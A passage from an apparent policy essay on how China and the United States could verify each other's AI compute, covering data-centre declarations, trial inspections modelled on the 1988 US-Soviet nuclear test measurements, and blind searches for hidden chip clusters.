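But the governments would have nothing to publish about dangerous training until they had laws against it, so this step would also test whether they were willing to pass any. Companies would object to exposing their secrets, and a confidential version for the other government could partly address this. Cases that began with a foreign tip would be the strongest evidence, because the host government did not choose them.

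The two governments could start by declaring only the chips in data centres above about 10 megawatts, which satellites can already find. Each side would lose little secrecy by naming sites the other can see, and each could compare the other's list with its own images, so an omission would be hard to explain. Later rounds could lower the threshold to 1,000 chips and then to 100. At 100 chips the list would start to be relevant to case B, but the other side's images would no longer help to check it.

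Both armed forces would complain that an enemy could use such a list to choose bombing targets. The United States would also have to disclose much more than China, since it holds most of the world's AI computing power. China's worry is that a truthful list would reveal smuggled Nvidia chips and help Washington enforce its export controls. American officials could promise not to use the list for that purpose, but after this month's Senate hearing on smuggling, Congress might not let them keep the promise.

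China and the United States should hold trial inspections, for which there is a good precedent. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites to compare methods of estimating its size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had gone unratified since 1974, partly because the United States doubted that it could verify Soviet compliance. Both countries ratified it in 1990, after adding new inspection rules.

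An AI equivalent could begin with one civilian data centre in each country. The host would offer five sites, and the visitors would choose one, count the chips in a sample of halls, install power meters and check the record of a single training run. Baker and colleagues call for pilots of this kind and for teams that try to defeat the equipment, because outsiders will probably be able to get around chip-based and network-based methods that have not been tested this way. A trial would show which methods work and how much they reveal. It would provide little evidence of the host's honesty, because a host that knew the inspectors were coming could prepare the site. Each side's security services would also suspect the visitors of spying.

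**Running the blind search** for hidden test clusters in both countries would replace the worked example's invented 10% monthly chance of finding a cluster with a measured one. If the organisers hid ten clusters of 1,000 chips and the true chance was 10%, the searchers would find about five within six months. One month would be too short, because at that rate they would find none in about a third of such tests. The chips could do ordinary paid work during the test, which would reduce the cost and make the clusters look more like real ones.

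Police forces might resist a test that could embarrass them, and criminals and foreign governments would learn from a poor result how easy it is to hide. The result would also apply only to places the searchers were allowed to enter. The test could cover case C only if each government let the organisers hide some of the clusters on military bases and let the searchers look for them there. Neither government has yet offered the other access even to a civilian data centre.
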